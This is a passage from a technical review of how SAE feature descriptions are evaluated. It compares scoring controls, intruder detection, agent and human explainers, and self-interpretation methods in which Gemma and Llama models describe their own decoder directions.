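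3. Reassign the descriptions at random among the features, so that none keeps its own, and score them again with the same scorer, prompt and passages.
4. On the same passages, compute the scores of simple rules that ignore the description, such as "yes if the middle token has a mark". Choose the rules before looking at the results.
5. Compare the scores feature by feature. Chen counts a score as evidence about the description only if it beats the best of these rules and the shuffled score falls to that rule's level or below.

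Steps 3 and 4 can give different verdicts, as the following simulation scores show:

| Scorer and passages | Own description | Shuffled description | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, new passages | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new passages | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| Jev, OpenAI's 400 neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 | 0.227 |

On OpenAI's neurons, Jev clearly uses the descriptions but still scores below a rule that only knows the order of the passages. The reason is that a correlation over all tokens combines two abilities, finding the active tokens within a passage and telling active passages from inactive ones. Chen separates them as

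$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} + \eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b.$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages and $r_b$ is the correlation between passage averages. The values $\eta$ and $\hat\eta$ measure how much of the variation in the true and predicted activations, respectively, lies between passages. On the new passages, the first term contributes 0.285 of Jev's 0.331, so most of its score comes from finding the right tokens. In OpenAI's data, a predictor that assigned every token its passage's true average activation would score 0.288, well above GPT-4's score.

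Paulo and colleagues used a version of the same control, with random descriptions as a baseline. The median fuzzing score for these descriptions was 0.51, which suggests that the scorer wasn't simply following the marks, since it would then have scored high even with the wrong description. But the control can miss a scorer that relies on the marks only when the description roughly fits the topic. A shuffled description also usually concerns an unrelated subject, so a description can beat it without being accurate. For example, "travel" would do far better than a description of legal terms on passages about Tokyo and Paris.

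### Comparing two explainers

A fuzzing score of 0.84 on Neuronpedia's passages is weak evidence of a description's quality, because a rule that uses no description can score 0.98. A difference between two explainers' scores is stronger evidence, provided both are tested with the same passages, marks and scorer. A scorer that relied entirely on the marks would give both descriptions the same score, so the marks are more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size.

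One flaw Chen found in Delphi benefits only external explainers. Delphi draws the explainer's examples and the test examples from the same random seed, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

Choosing the better description for a single feature takes more data than these tests usually have. Chen scored all 105 Neuronpedia descriptions of the 49 features on both the stored and the new passages. The same description ranked first on both sets for 36 features, compared with about 24 expected by chance. But the top description differed between two halves of the same set almost as often as it did between the two sets. With around ten new passages per feature, the scorer couldn't reliably rank the descriptions, so the experiment can't show whether the cue changes the ranking.

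Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the explainer. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the scoring of the same features while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

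An ICC near 1 means that the same features score well every time, and an ICC near 0 means that the change reshuffles them. When the researchers only reworded the descriptions, detection had an ICC of 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on another, and simulation did about as well. For fuzzing the values were 0.24 and 0.27. This matters here because self-interpretation tends to produce dictionary-style definitions and external pipelines produce summaries of passages, so part of a fuzzing difference between them could come from phrasing. (A low ICC can also occur when the features barely differ from one another, so these values don't prove that fuzzing scores moved a great deal.)

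Drawing a different random sample of activating examples made the scores even less consistent, with ICCs of 0.18 and 0.07 for detection and about zero for simulation. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so a comparison over hundreds of features is much safer than a claim about the ten best. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating any evaluation with several independent draws and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning. They used only one scorer, Gemini Flash, and at most 267 features per condition.

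### Separating the feature from its description

A low score can mean that the description is bad or that the feature has no clear pattern to describe. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests the feature directly with intruder detection. A person or a language model sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The active tokens are marked in the four passages, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. The evaluator must pick the intruder, and a random guess is correct 20% of the time. The test uses no description, so a poor one can't lower the result.

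The two researchers themselves found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results correlated strongly with theirs (0.84), but Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, so a weak evaluator can make a good feature look meaningless.

Across the same features, intruder accuracy correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.74 for Claude and 0.69 for the human evaluators, and with detection scores at 0.59 and 0.50. The correlation with fuzzing may be stronger because fuzzing also marks tokens. Both scores are meant to grade descriptions, but they depend a good deal on the feature.

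If a description scores badly even though the intruder is easy to find, the fault lies in the description or the scorer. If the intruder is also hard to find, the feature is the more likely cause. A comparison of self-interpretation with an external pipeline could sensibly start with features whose intruders are easy to find, since both explainers had something to find there. Intruder detection also needs to be checked, and Chen's audit didn't cover it. Its random marks could reveal the intruder, for example by being scattered when the real ones are adjacent.

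A feature may follow an obvious pattern without reflecting anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with randomised weights. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while a control that replaced the input with noise scored near chance. Features of the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which are easy to describe correctly. The descriptions and scores can therefore both be sound, but a high score does not prove that training produced the feature.

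### An agent, Delphi and human experts

If the explainer were what held scores back, more effort should raise them. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools for looking up examples, writing test sentences, amplifying a feature and scoring its own drafts. They compared this agent with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers on 27 features of Gemma 2 2B. The post's summary sets the human detection score of 58% beside averages for the other two, so the full results are a fairer comparison:

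| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent roughly matched Delphi and cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. The experts ranked last, but almost all of their shortfall came from the two tests in which a language model has to apply the description.

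One feature suggests why. Delphi described it as "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% in detection. The human description named "so" in "so far" or "thus far" and "to" in "to date", and it scored 59%. The human description covers every passage that Delphi's covers, so a scorer that applied it correctly could do worse only by accepting inactive passages that contain "thus far" or "to date", which would be rare in a random sample. More likely, the scorer failed to apply the more complicated description, which would be a fault in the score.

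Other faults lie in the description. When Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 features by hand, they rejected 19. Seven missed part of the pattern or were too broad, and another seven described a feature's input when its effect on the model's output explained it better. Two were factually wrong and three were hard to read. Detection scores can hide such faults. For one feature that anticipates words related to applications, a human description of its effect on the output scored 55% in detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

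Parkhamchuk and Payne offer their results as weak evidence that the features limit the scores. The best score by any method averaged 91.6% on features concentrated on a single token and 76.7% on the most diffuse ones. The drop could come from the features, as they suggest, or from a scorer that has trouble with complicated descriptions. Their agent learned little from access to the score. It once made 45 attempts at rewording a description, gaining 2%, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest score beat both the agent and Delphi.

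### When explainers disagree about a feature

Several explainers can also serve as a check on one another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, collected descriptions of 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Their software splits the descriptions into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings and computes a consensus score:

$$S=\frac1N\sum_k \frac{|E_k|-1}{N-1}\sum_{(e,j)\in C_k}\frac1{p_e}.$$

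$N$ is the number of explainers, $C_k$ is a group of phrases, $|E_k|$ is the number of explainers with a phrase in that group, and $p_e$ is the number of phrases that explainer $e$ wrote. Suppose one explainer writes "names of cities", another writes "cities and towns", and a third writes "travel destinations" and "capitalised words". Only the first two phrases belong in the same group, so the score is 0.33. If the third explainer had written "major cities" instead of "travel destinations", the score would be 0.83.

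Disagreement doesn't show whether the problem is the feature or its descriptions, so Kim and colleagues had three experts compare the descriptions with 20 activating passages per feature. The feature is the problem if its passages have no common pattern, and the descriptions are the problem if they miss a pattern that the passages share, such as a word ending or a topic. Each expert labelled about 100 features, and a classifier extended the labels to the rest. By this count, 45% to 51% of the features had good descriptions, roughly 45% had no coherent pattern, and only 5% to 9% had a pattern that the explainers had missed.

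The individual labels are less reliable than the overall results. A team member separately labelled 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Against those labels, the experts' combined labels reached an F1 of 0.62, averaged over the five categories, while labels from the classifier alone reached 0.23 to 0.29. The explainers also worked from different selections of passages, which may account for some of their disagreement.

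Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with thresholds on the scores. This automatic version counted as well-explained 58% of the features in which the experts found no coherent pattern. The threshold was lenient, requiring an average score of only 0.35 on tests where chance is 0.5, but the scores still didn't sort these features as the experts did. The experts' judgment is also limited, because it relies on the passages that activate a feature. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features defined by their effect on the output may need their own category, and some of those could look like noise when judged by their inputs.

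## An untrained Gemma 2B against Neuronpedia labels

In August 2024, Kharlapenko and colleagues made the first direct comparison of the two approaches on SAE features. They had an unmodified Gemma 2B define its own decoder directions, then compared the definitions with Neuronpedia's labels. Both explainers are weak by later standards, and the researchers judged which descriptions were correct themselves. The study still matters because later work reuses its prompt and because it found two lasting problems. The definitions depend heavily on the size of the inserted vector, and they often give the meaning of a word without the word itself.

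### SelfIE and Patchscopes

The method builds on two others from the same year. A language model can summarise a message in its prompt, and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) replaces that message with one of the model's own activations. The prompt for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat contained five copies of a placeholder token, followed by the start of a reply introducing a summary. At layer 3, the researchers overwrote all five placeholders with the activation, and the model then wrote the summary.

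A model tends to keep writing after it has run out of information from the vector. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained only the mountain. Chen and colleagues therefore compute a relevancy score for each word $t_i$ of the summary:

$$\text{relevancy}(t_i)=P(t_i\mid I,\,t_{<i},\,\mathbf{h})-P(t_i\mid I,\,t_{<i}).$$

Here $I$ is the prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the text so far and $\mathbf{h}$ is the inserted activation. The score is high if inserting the activation makes the word much more likely, and near zero if the model would have written the word anyway.

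To test the method, they asked the model which of two states an object in a text game was in. The method recovered 60% to 80% of the states, about as many as a simple classifier trained on 100 examples. Smaller models did worse, mostly because they often failed to follow the instructions. The 7B model gave neither option in 27% of cases, compared with under 4% for the 70B model, but was about as accurate when it chose one. This is a concern for Gemma 2B, which is even smaller.

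In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) describe such methods in general terms. A researcher chooses a prompt, a model to run it on, a position and layer at which to insert the activation, and a function $f$ that transforms the activation first. In one example, they took Vicuna 13B's activation at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" and inserted it into a prompt that asked for a description. The activation from layer 1 or 2 produced "Country in the United Kingdom", the one from layer 5 produced a description of the title given to the Prince of Wales's wife, and the one from layer 6 produced a description of Diana herself.

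They warn that the layers after the insertion can add knowledge that wasn't in the vector, so a correct description doesn't prove that the vector contained everything described. They also warn that inserting the vector at a late layer leaves traces of the placeholder in the earlier layers, where later tokens can still attend to them. Chen and colleagues likewise found that insertion worked better before about layer 20 of the 70B model.

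### Inserting a decoder direction

Kharlapenko and colleagues prompt the model to explain a feature by asking for the meaning of a placeholder, "X". They also start the model's reply with "The meaning of the word 'X' is" and an opening quotation mark, so the placeholder appears twice. At layer 2, they replace the activation at each "X" with $s\,\mathbf{d}$, the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ multiplied by the injection scale $s$. Inserting the vector at layer 0 or in place of the token's input embedding also works. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model completes the definition, drawing on the inserted vector for each token it generates.

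Supplying the first words of the reply makes it hard for a small model to give an unrelated answer. The features in the main evaluation came from layer 6, so the method also assumes that a direction means much the same at layer 2 as at layer 6. Chen and colleagues made a similar assumption, reasoning that each layer adds its output to a running sum, so the layers should share a format.

The two earlier studies inserted activations, which have a natural size, but this one inserts a decoder direction, whose length is largely a convention. Doubling the direction's length and halving the feature's strength on every token would leave the SAE's reconstruction unchanged, so the researcher has to choose $s$.

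### Choosing the injection scale

If $s$ is too small, the model produces definitions that contradict one another, presumably because the signal is too weak to detect. If $s$ is too large, it falls back on generic phrases such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The best scale differs between features, and Pepper and colleagues note that most features have only a narrow range that works. Without an automatic way to choose, a person would have to read the definitions at every scale and guess which one is right.

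Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for signs of a good scale inside the model. Their first measure, self-similarity, checks whether the feature's direction is still present at layer 16, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its definition:

$$\text{self-similarity}(s)=\frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{16}(s)}{\|\mathbf{d}\|\,\|\mathbf{h}_{16}(s)\|}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It identifies scales that are too small, but it keeps rising after the definitions have become generic.

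The second measure is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of the definition:

$$H(s)=-\sum_t P(t\mid s\,\mathbf{d})\,\log P(t\mid s\,\mathbf{d}).$$

Entropy is low when the model is confident about the first token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. It tends to grow at large scales, where the definitions become generic, and often has a local minimum at scales between 30 and 50, near the best scale. But its overall minimum is usually at a smaller scale, sometimes zero, where the vector has no influence. The researchers offer a theoretical argument for using entropy but say their preliminary experiments gave it little support.

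Since the two measures fail at opposite ends, the researchers normalise both and combine them with a weight $w$:

$$\text{composite}(s)=w\cdot\text{self-similarity}(s)-(1-w)\cdot H(s).$$

Made-up values with $w=0.5$ show how this works:

| Injection scale | Self-similarity (normalised) | Entropy (normalised) | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 150 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

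Self-similarity alone would select a scale of 150 and entropy alone would select 5, while the composite selects 40. The composite placed the best scale among its top three far more often than either measure did alone. The researchers didn't tune $w$ much, and they said in the comments that random spikes in the curves sometimes made the composite select a poor scale.

Self-similarity can also be used to detect when the method has failed. A feature whose self-similarity stays low at every scale is usually hard to explain, and a peak above roughly 0.01 generally indicates success, although the right threshold varies by layer. This check can be wrong in both directions. A feature for references from "the first" to "the second" had low self-similarity but a partly correct definition, while one for "Sara" and "trace" had high self-similarity and a wrong definition.

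### Agreement with Neuronpedia's labels

Kharlapenko and colleagues evaluated half of the 16,384 features in Neuronpedia's layer 6 dictionary for Gemma 2B. They generated 32 definitions per feature at scales from 0 to 200 and removed cases with low peak self-similarity. This filter favours self-interpretation because it excludes many of the features on which Gemma was likely to fail, and no similar filter excluded features that the external labels were likely to get wrong.

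Llama 70B then judged whether the definitions agreed with Neuronpedia's label. It found agreement for about 51% of features when given all 32 definitions and about 54% when given only the composite's top three. If one matching definition had been enough, the top three could not have beaten the full set, so the additional definitions probably caused the judge to miss some matches. The test had no baseline with mismatched labels to show how often the judge found agreement by chance.

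The researchers next drew 100 features at random from those on which the judge had found disagreement with all 32 definitions, and read them by hand. They did this twice, once accepting definitions that conveyed the broader meaning of a concept and once more strictly:

| Verdict | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only Gemma's definition correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the Neuronpedia label correct | 9 | 21 |
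| Both correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both correct, but Gemma's correct definition not in the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both incorrect | 15 | 15 |
| Feature difficult to interpret | 8 | 5 |

These results cover only disagreements. If about 49% of the features were disagreements, only Gemma was right on roughly 16% of all features under the lenient reading, and only the label was right on 4%. Under the strict reading, each was right alone on about 10%. The remaining 51% weren't checked by hand, so the two descriptions may have agreed on something false. The judge also wrongly flagged some disagreements, since both descriptions were correct in 35 of the 100 it flagged under the lenient reading and 39 under the strict one.

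The strict result is less close than 20 to 21 suggests if a reader sees only Gemma's top three definitions. Across all rows, the external label was correct for 60 features, while one of Gemma's top three definitions was correct for 49. Gemma produced a correct definition for another ten, but the composite ranked it below the top three. On the lenient reading, the totals are 63 for Gemma's top three and 44 for the labels.

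Those totals also show a problem with the judgments. The stricter standard was meant to apply to Gemma's definitions, so the number of correct external labels should have stayed about the same, but it rose from 44 to 60. Even if all eight features in the "difficult to interpret" row moved into the correct group, at least eight other labels must have changed from wrong to right between readings. The lenient result of 33 to 9 may therefore have arisen partly because the labels were judged more harshly in that reading.

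A reader asked in the comments how Kharlapenko and colleagues had established the ground truth. They replied that they had looked at random examples from different activation levels and used their own judgment, which they called a "potentially very inaccurate" proxy. They had built an automatic scoring pipeline with Llama 3 70B but recalled that it was too slow to score several definitions per feature. The reader was sceptical of human judgment, having seen features that seemed to represent a word but turned out to be active on only some occurrences of it, with no visible pattern.

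The Neuronpedia labels used for comparison were also weak, because GPT-3.5 had written them from only a few examples. Neuronpedia's entry for one feature in this dictionary gives only "instructions or steps for a specific task", without a score. The researchers weren't confident in recommending their method over an external pipeline. They recommended reading both descriptions, since the two methods make different errors. External labels have since improved, and the explainers now include GPT-5 and Claude. Untrained self-interpretation scored below Neuronpedia's labels when Li and colleagues tested it by simulation and when Pepper and colleagues tested it by detection.

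### The meaning without the word

The lenient reading was a response to features like the "compile" one, for which Gemma described compiling in general and the external label identified the word. This error is worse when a feature depends on spelling. Feature 14054 is active only on words that begin with "Char". Gemma's definitions included "a give or gift", apparently from "charity", and something "beautiful, pleasant, or charming". Each definition fits one such word, but neither shows that the feature tracks those four letters. A scorer using either definition would probably miss passages about Charlie or charcoal.

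To recover the token, Kharlapenko and colleagues tried a second prompt, asking the model to repeat "X" four times exactly as written. They started the reply with three numbered copies of "X", replaced each with the feature's vector, and had the model write the fourth. This recovered the activating token to some extent, including for "Char". Failures are also easier to spot than with definitions, since the model then usually writes a blank or copies the word "repeat" from the prompt. But self-similarity follows much the same curve with both prompts, so the second doesn't help with features whose signal is too weak for the first.

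One reader found that at large scales the definitions drifted towards letters of the alphabet, apparently because the model was still responding to the letter "X" used as the placeholder. The reader shortened the prompt and replaced "X" with the special token Gemma uses for undecipherable text, and reported that the model then produced the exact token for the "Char" feature about 80% of the time. The definitions around it were often still wrong. One described "char" as an adjective for something small, light or thin.

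The same reader then combined both kinds of evidence in a prompt containing five to ten of the feature's activating examples from Neuronpedia, with the feature's vector replacing the active tokens. Gemma wrote "compile" at every scale from 10 to 100. This is promising, but a model might guess the missing word from a sentence about using web beacons to "…information about your interaction with such emails". Running the same passages with an empty placeholder would show how much the vector contributed, but the reader didn't report doing this. The approach also failed on a feature for pairs of names, which Gemma had partly explained when given a shorter prompt without examples.

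Later work suggests a model can learn to name the token from the vector alone. Meng and colleagues report a feature whose strongest activations are consistently on "forever". Their fine-tuned model described it as "forever", while the Neuronpedia label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states".

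## Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 to describe its own features

Gemma 2B had no training in defining its own features, and its answers depended heavily on the injection scale. Li and colleagues instead trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B for the task, using decoder directions from the original model paired with the features' Neuronpedia labels, and then tested it on features it had not seen. They reported in November 2025 (revised February 2026) that the copy's descriptions scored slightly higher in simulation than the labels. They also trained other models on the same vectors, which makes the study the main test of privileged access for feature descriptions.

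### Training on Neuronpedia's labels

The features come from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The explainer receives a prompt that asks what a feature means at a certain layer, with the decoder direction $v$ in place of a word's embedding. Training makes the explainer more likely to reply with the feature's label by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\big[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}(E \mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell)\big].$$

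Here $E$ is the label, $\ell$ is the layer, and $p_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the probability that the explainer assigns to the label. $\Pi_\ell$ is a linear map that translates the vector for a model with a different activation space; a copy of Llama 3.1 8B doesn't need it. The objective rewards only agreement with the label. The explainer receives no passages that activate the feature and no signal about whether its description would predict activations. If many labels share an error, the explainer will learn it.

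Like the untrained method, this one assumes that a direction from a late layer keeps its meaning near the model's input. That seems to hold for Llama. When Li and colleagues removed the layer number from the prompt, 77% of the tokens in the descriptions stayed the same. When they gave a wrong number, 75% did. Early attempts with vectors from model components outside the running sum that connects the layers went badly.

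For the test, they held out 50 features from each of 31 layers, or 1,550 in total. (Neuronpedia had no features for the remaining layer.)

### Scores on the held-out features

The main measure is a simulation score. Li and colleagues trained a simulator, a language model that predicts from a description how active a feature will be on each token, using Neuronpedia labels and web text. They compute the correlation between predicted and true activations within each passage, average over passages and multiply by 100. A description therefore scores well only if it helps the simulator predict which tokens within a passage activate the feature. Separating active passages from inactive ones does not raise the score.

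As a second measure, GPT-4.1-mini scored how similar each description was to the Neuronpedia label, also on a scale up to 100. To check this scoring, a human annotator chose the better description in each of 100 pairs. The annotator and GPT-4.1-mini made the same choice on 64 pairs and opposite choices on 3. On the other 33, one of them rated the pair a tie.

Li and colleagues use two baselines. The nearest-neighbour method finds the training feature whose direction is most similar to the new feature's and copies its label. The untrained baseline, which they call SelfIE after the method it builds on, inserts the new feature's vector into an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt adapted from Kharlapenko and colleagues. It tries five injection scales and keeps the best of the five definitions.

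| Source of the description | SAE features: similarity to label | SAE features: simulation | Full activations: simulation | Activation differences: simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned, aligned map | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
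| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned, random map | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

Fine-tuning raised Llama's score on SAE features from 36.4, well below the labels' score, to 45.1, slightly above it. The score without fine-tuning is an upper bound, because it uses the best of five definitions. Copying the label of the nearest feature scores only 33.7, so the fine-tuned model does more than recall labels from similar features.

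The lead over the labels is small, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points on the two scores, but it is probably real. Li and colleagues also trained a second version of the same model with LoRA (a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them). It reached 45.6, and the labels scored significantly lower in a paired test. But the labels are the only entry in the table that comes from a model reading passages, and an explainer that wrote better labels from the same passages might have scored above 45. The results so far show that a model reading vectors can match, and slightly exceed, the external pipeline that supplied its training data.

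### How a student can beat its labels

An explainer trained only to imitate labels can describe features better than the labels do, for instance when the labels contain errors that it can't predict from the vector. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 training features have similar decoder directions and respond to contrasts such as "rather than". Sixty of their labels mention contrasts, and the other forty are each wrong in a different way. The explainer can't predict which features have bad labels, so its most probable answer for any vector of this kind is a phrase about contrasts. If a held-out feature of the same kind has a wrong label, the explainer will describe it better than the label does.

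Li and colleagues report a feature that is active on "rather than…" and "not…". Its Neuronpedia label refers to technical terms for computational or algorithmic processes, while the fine-tuned model described it as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". The judge only measures similarity to the label, so it would count the better description as a failure.

To find out how common such cases are, they examined 100 of the fine-tuned model's outputs that the judge had scored zero:

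| Source of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong, noisy or ambiguous Neuronpedia label | 43.5% |
| Error by the explainer | 27% |
| Feature so rarely active that its description is hard to predict | 18% |
| Error by the judge | 11% |

The explainer described the feature incorrectly in the 18% of cases with rarely active features. Its share of the errors is 45% if these cases count against it and 27% if they don't. Either way, bad labels account for a large part of the apparent failures.

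These percentages apply only to the outputs that scored zero, so they don't mean that 43.5% of Neuronpedia's labels are bad. The analysis also leaves out cases where the explainer and the label agree, even though both could be wrong in the same way. Training the explainer to imitate labels can average out scattered errors but not consistent ones. If labels for a certain kind of feature are always too broad, or always name the topic when the feature tracks a particular word, the explainer will learn to make the same error, and the judge would give it full marks.

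The two-point lead may also come from how activation is defined. Li and colleagues define a feature's activation by its decoder direction $v$, while the passages used to write Neuronpedia's labels depend on the SAE's encoder. If the scoring followed the decoder definition for SAE features, it tested the labels against a slightly different quantity from the one they were written to describe. The fine-tuned model, however, received the same vector that the score uses.

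Pepper and colleagues report that their small adapter also outperforms the labels it was trained on.

### Whether the simulator favours Neuronpedia's style

The simulator was trained on Neuronpedia labels, which are typically short phrases about when a feature is active. The fine-tuned models write descriptions in the same style, but the untrained model writes dictionary definitions, which differ in form from most of those labels. Some of the gap between 36.4 and 45.1 could therefore come from the form of the descriptions rather than their content.

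Two results suggest that the effect isn't large. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded descriptions, the ranking of features by simulation score stayed mostly the same, although their scorer was a general-purpose model without this special training. On full activations, the untrained model's definitions scored 43.3 with the same simulator, well above the descriptions from the fine-tuned Qwen and 70B models, which wrote in Neuronpedia's style. A direct test would be to have a language model rewrite the untrained model's definitions as labels without adding information, then score both versions.

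Style is a weaker explanation for the fine-tuned model's lead over Neuronpedia's own labels, since those labels are already in Neuronpedia's style. It could still contribute a little, because the fine-tuned model tends to produce the most typical label for a given kind of vector, and the simulator was probably trained most on typical labels.

The trained simulator may also be able to guess active tokens without using the descriptions, as Chen's text encoder kept most of its score even when the descriptions were blank. If so, all the scores in the SAE column include a shared amount that doesn't depend on the descriptions, and the differences between explainers are proportionally larger than they look. Scoring shuffled descriptions would measure this amount.

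### Other models reading the same vectors

The rest of the table compares the fine-tuned models with one another. Li and colleagues gave them all the same vectors and labels, so only the explainer changes. If Llama scored best here, that would support the privileged-access hypothesis, but it would not show that vectors are better evidence than passages.

A different model has to translate the vector before explaining it. Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 entries, as Llama's do, but the same position doesn't represent the same thing in both models. The 70B model's activations have 8,192 entries. Li and colleagues therefore randomly initialized a separate map $\Pi_\ell$ for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and trained it along with the explainer.

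With a random starting map, the 70B model scored 39.5 on SAE features, below the 45.1 that the 8B Llama scored when explaining its own features. Li and colleagues then ran both models on the same web text and fitted the starting map so that each translated activation was close to the 70B model's own activation. This fitting requires no labels. With the aligned map, the 70B model scored 45.2, about the same as the 8B model.

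Llama 3 8B needs no map and scored 44.6, which is not significantly below the best result. It is a separate model from Llama 3.1 8B, with the same architecture and very similar training. The main difference is that Llama 3.1 8B was trained further on longer and more multilingual text. According to the hypothesis, Llama 3 8B should have been worse than Llama 3.1 8B at explaining Llama 3.1 8B, but it did about equally well in every column of the table.

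So on SAE features, an explainer gains no clear advantage from being the same model, only from having similar activations or a good translation. The results on full activations look more favourable to the hypothesis. Here the vector is the complete activation at one token of a web page, which none of the explainers had trained on. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7, the aligned 70B model 33.8 and Qwen 21.1. Even the untrained Llama scored 43.3, higher than the trained 70B and Qwen models. But Llama 3 8B scored 49.3, so the advantage again extends to a closely related model.

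Much of the gap probably comes from the maps. Qwen's map was trained to translate decoder directions, one feature at a time, but a full activation contains many features, along with the SAE's constant term and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The map mattered a lot for the 70B model, where aligning it in advance raised the score from 12.6 to 33.8 with the same model and labels. The random map hurt the 70B model especially because LoRA training limited how much both the model and the map could change. Li and colleagues did not try an aligned map for Qwen, so we can't tell whether its score of 21.1 reflects a poor translation or a lack of privileged access.

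They also measured how similar each model's activations are to those of Llama 3.1 8B on the same text:

| Explainer | Similarity by dot product | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85% | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned map | 21% | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 40.6 | 21.1 |

On full activations, the scores follow the order of similarity exactly. On SAE features, the 70B model is an exception and scores highest, perhaps because its greater ability makes up for an imperfect translation. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, and they also differ in size and training. Still, the results fit an explanation based on similarity better than one based on a model's special knowledge of itself.

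A smaller experiment on Gemma 2 9B's features supports the same conclusion. Judged by similarity to Neuronpedia's labels, Gemma 2 9B scored 43.5 on its own features and Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.5 on the same features, as the hypothesis predicts. But the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57.1, nearly 14 points more than the model whose features it was describing. Li and colleagues attribute this to abilities that instruction tuning adds, which they say outweigh the small difference in activations between the two versions. They report no simulation scores for Gemma, so the tuned version may also have gained partly by copying the labels' style better.

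The distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants good descriptions. A copy of the model under study is a convenient explainer because it needs no map, and a model eight or nine times larger did no better on these tests. The distinction does matter for claims about introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that even true privileged access would not establish introspection. They point out that a model performs sentiment analysis by reading its own hidden states, yet nobody takes this as evidence that it examines those states. They ask for evidence that a model represents facts about its own representations, in addition to using them. Turning an inserted vector into a phrase could be ordinary processing of an unusual input, and the scores that favour Llama are compatible with that.

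### How many labels the explainer needs

The clearest practical advantage of using the same model is that it needs fewer labels. Li and colleagues trained explainers on subsets of different sizes and plotted the judge's scores. With 1,024 features per layer, which they give as 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B had already reached 71% of its final score, compared with 35% for Qwen and 55% for the nearest-neighbour method. Converting these percentages into approximate scores makes them easier to compare:

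| Explainer | No labels | 0.8% of the features | All of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 54 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 25 | 70 |
| Nearest neighbour | – | 32 | 59 |

Llama trained on 0.8% of the features performs nearly as well as the nearest-neighbour method does with all of them. This result is the basis for the claim that self-explanation is about a hundred times more data-efficient than that baseline. The exact ratio is uncertain because the paper gives the dictionary size both as 131,000 features per layer and as 131,000 in total. The 0.8% figure is consistent with the per-layer size.

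The 71% is less impressive than it sounds, because the untrained model already gets more than half of the final score. Training on the first 0.8% of the features adds about 14 points, and training on the remaining 99.2% adds another 22. That 0.8% is 1,024 features in each of 31 layers, or about 32,000 labels. An external pipeline has to write these labels, so a laboratory with a new model would need to run one on at least a small part of the dictionary before it could train an explainer this way.

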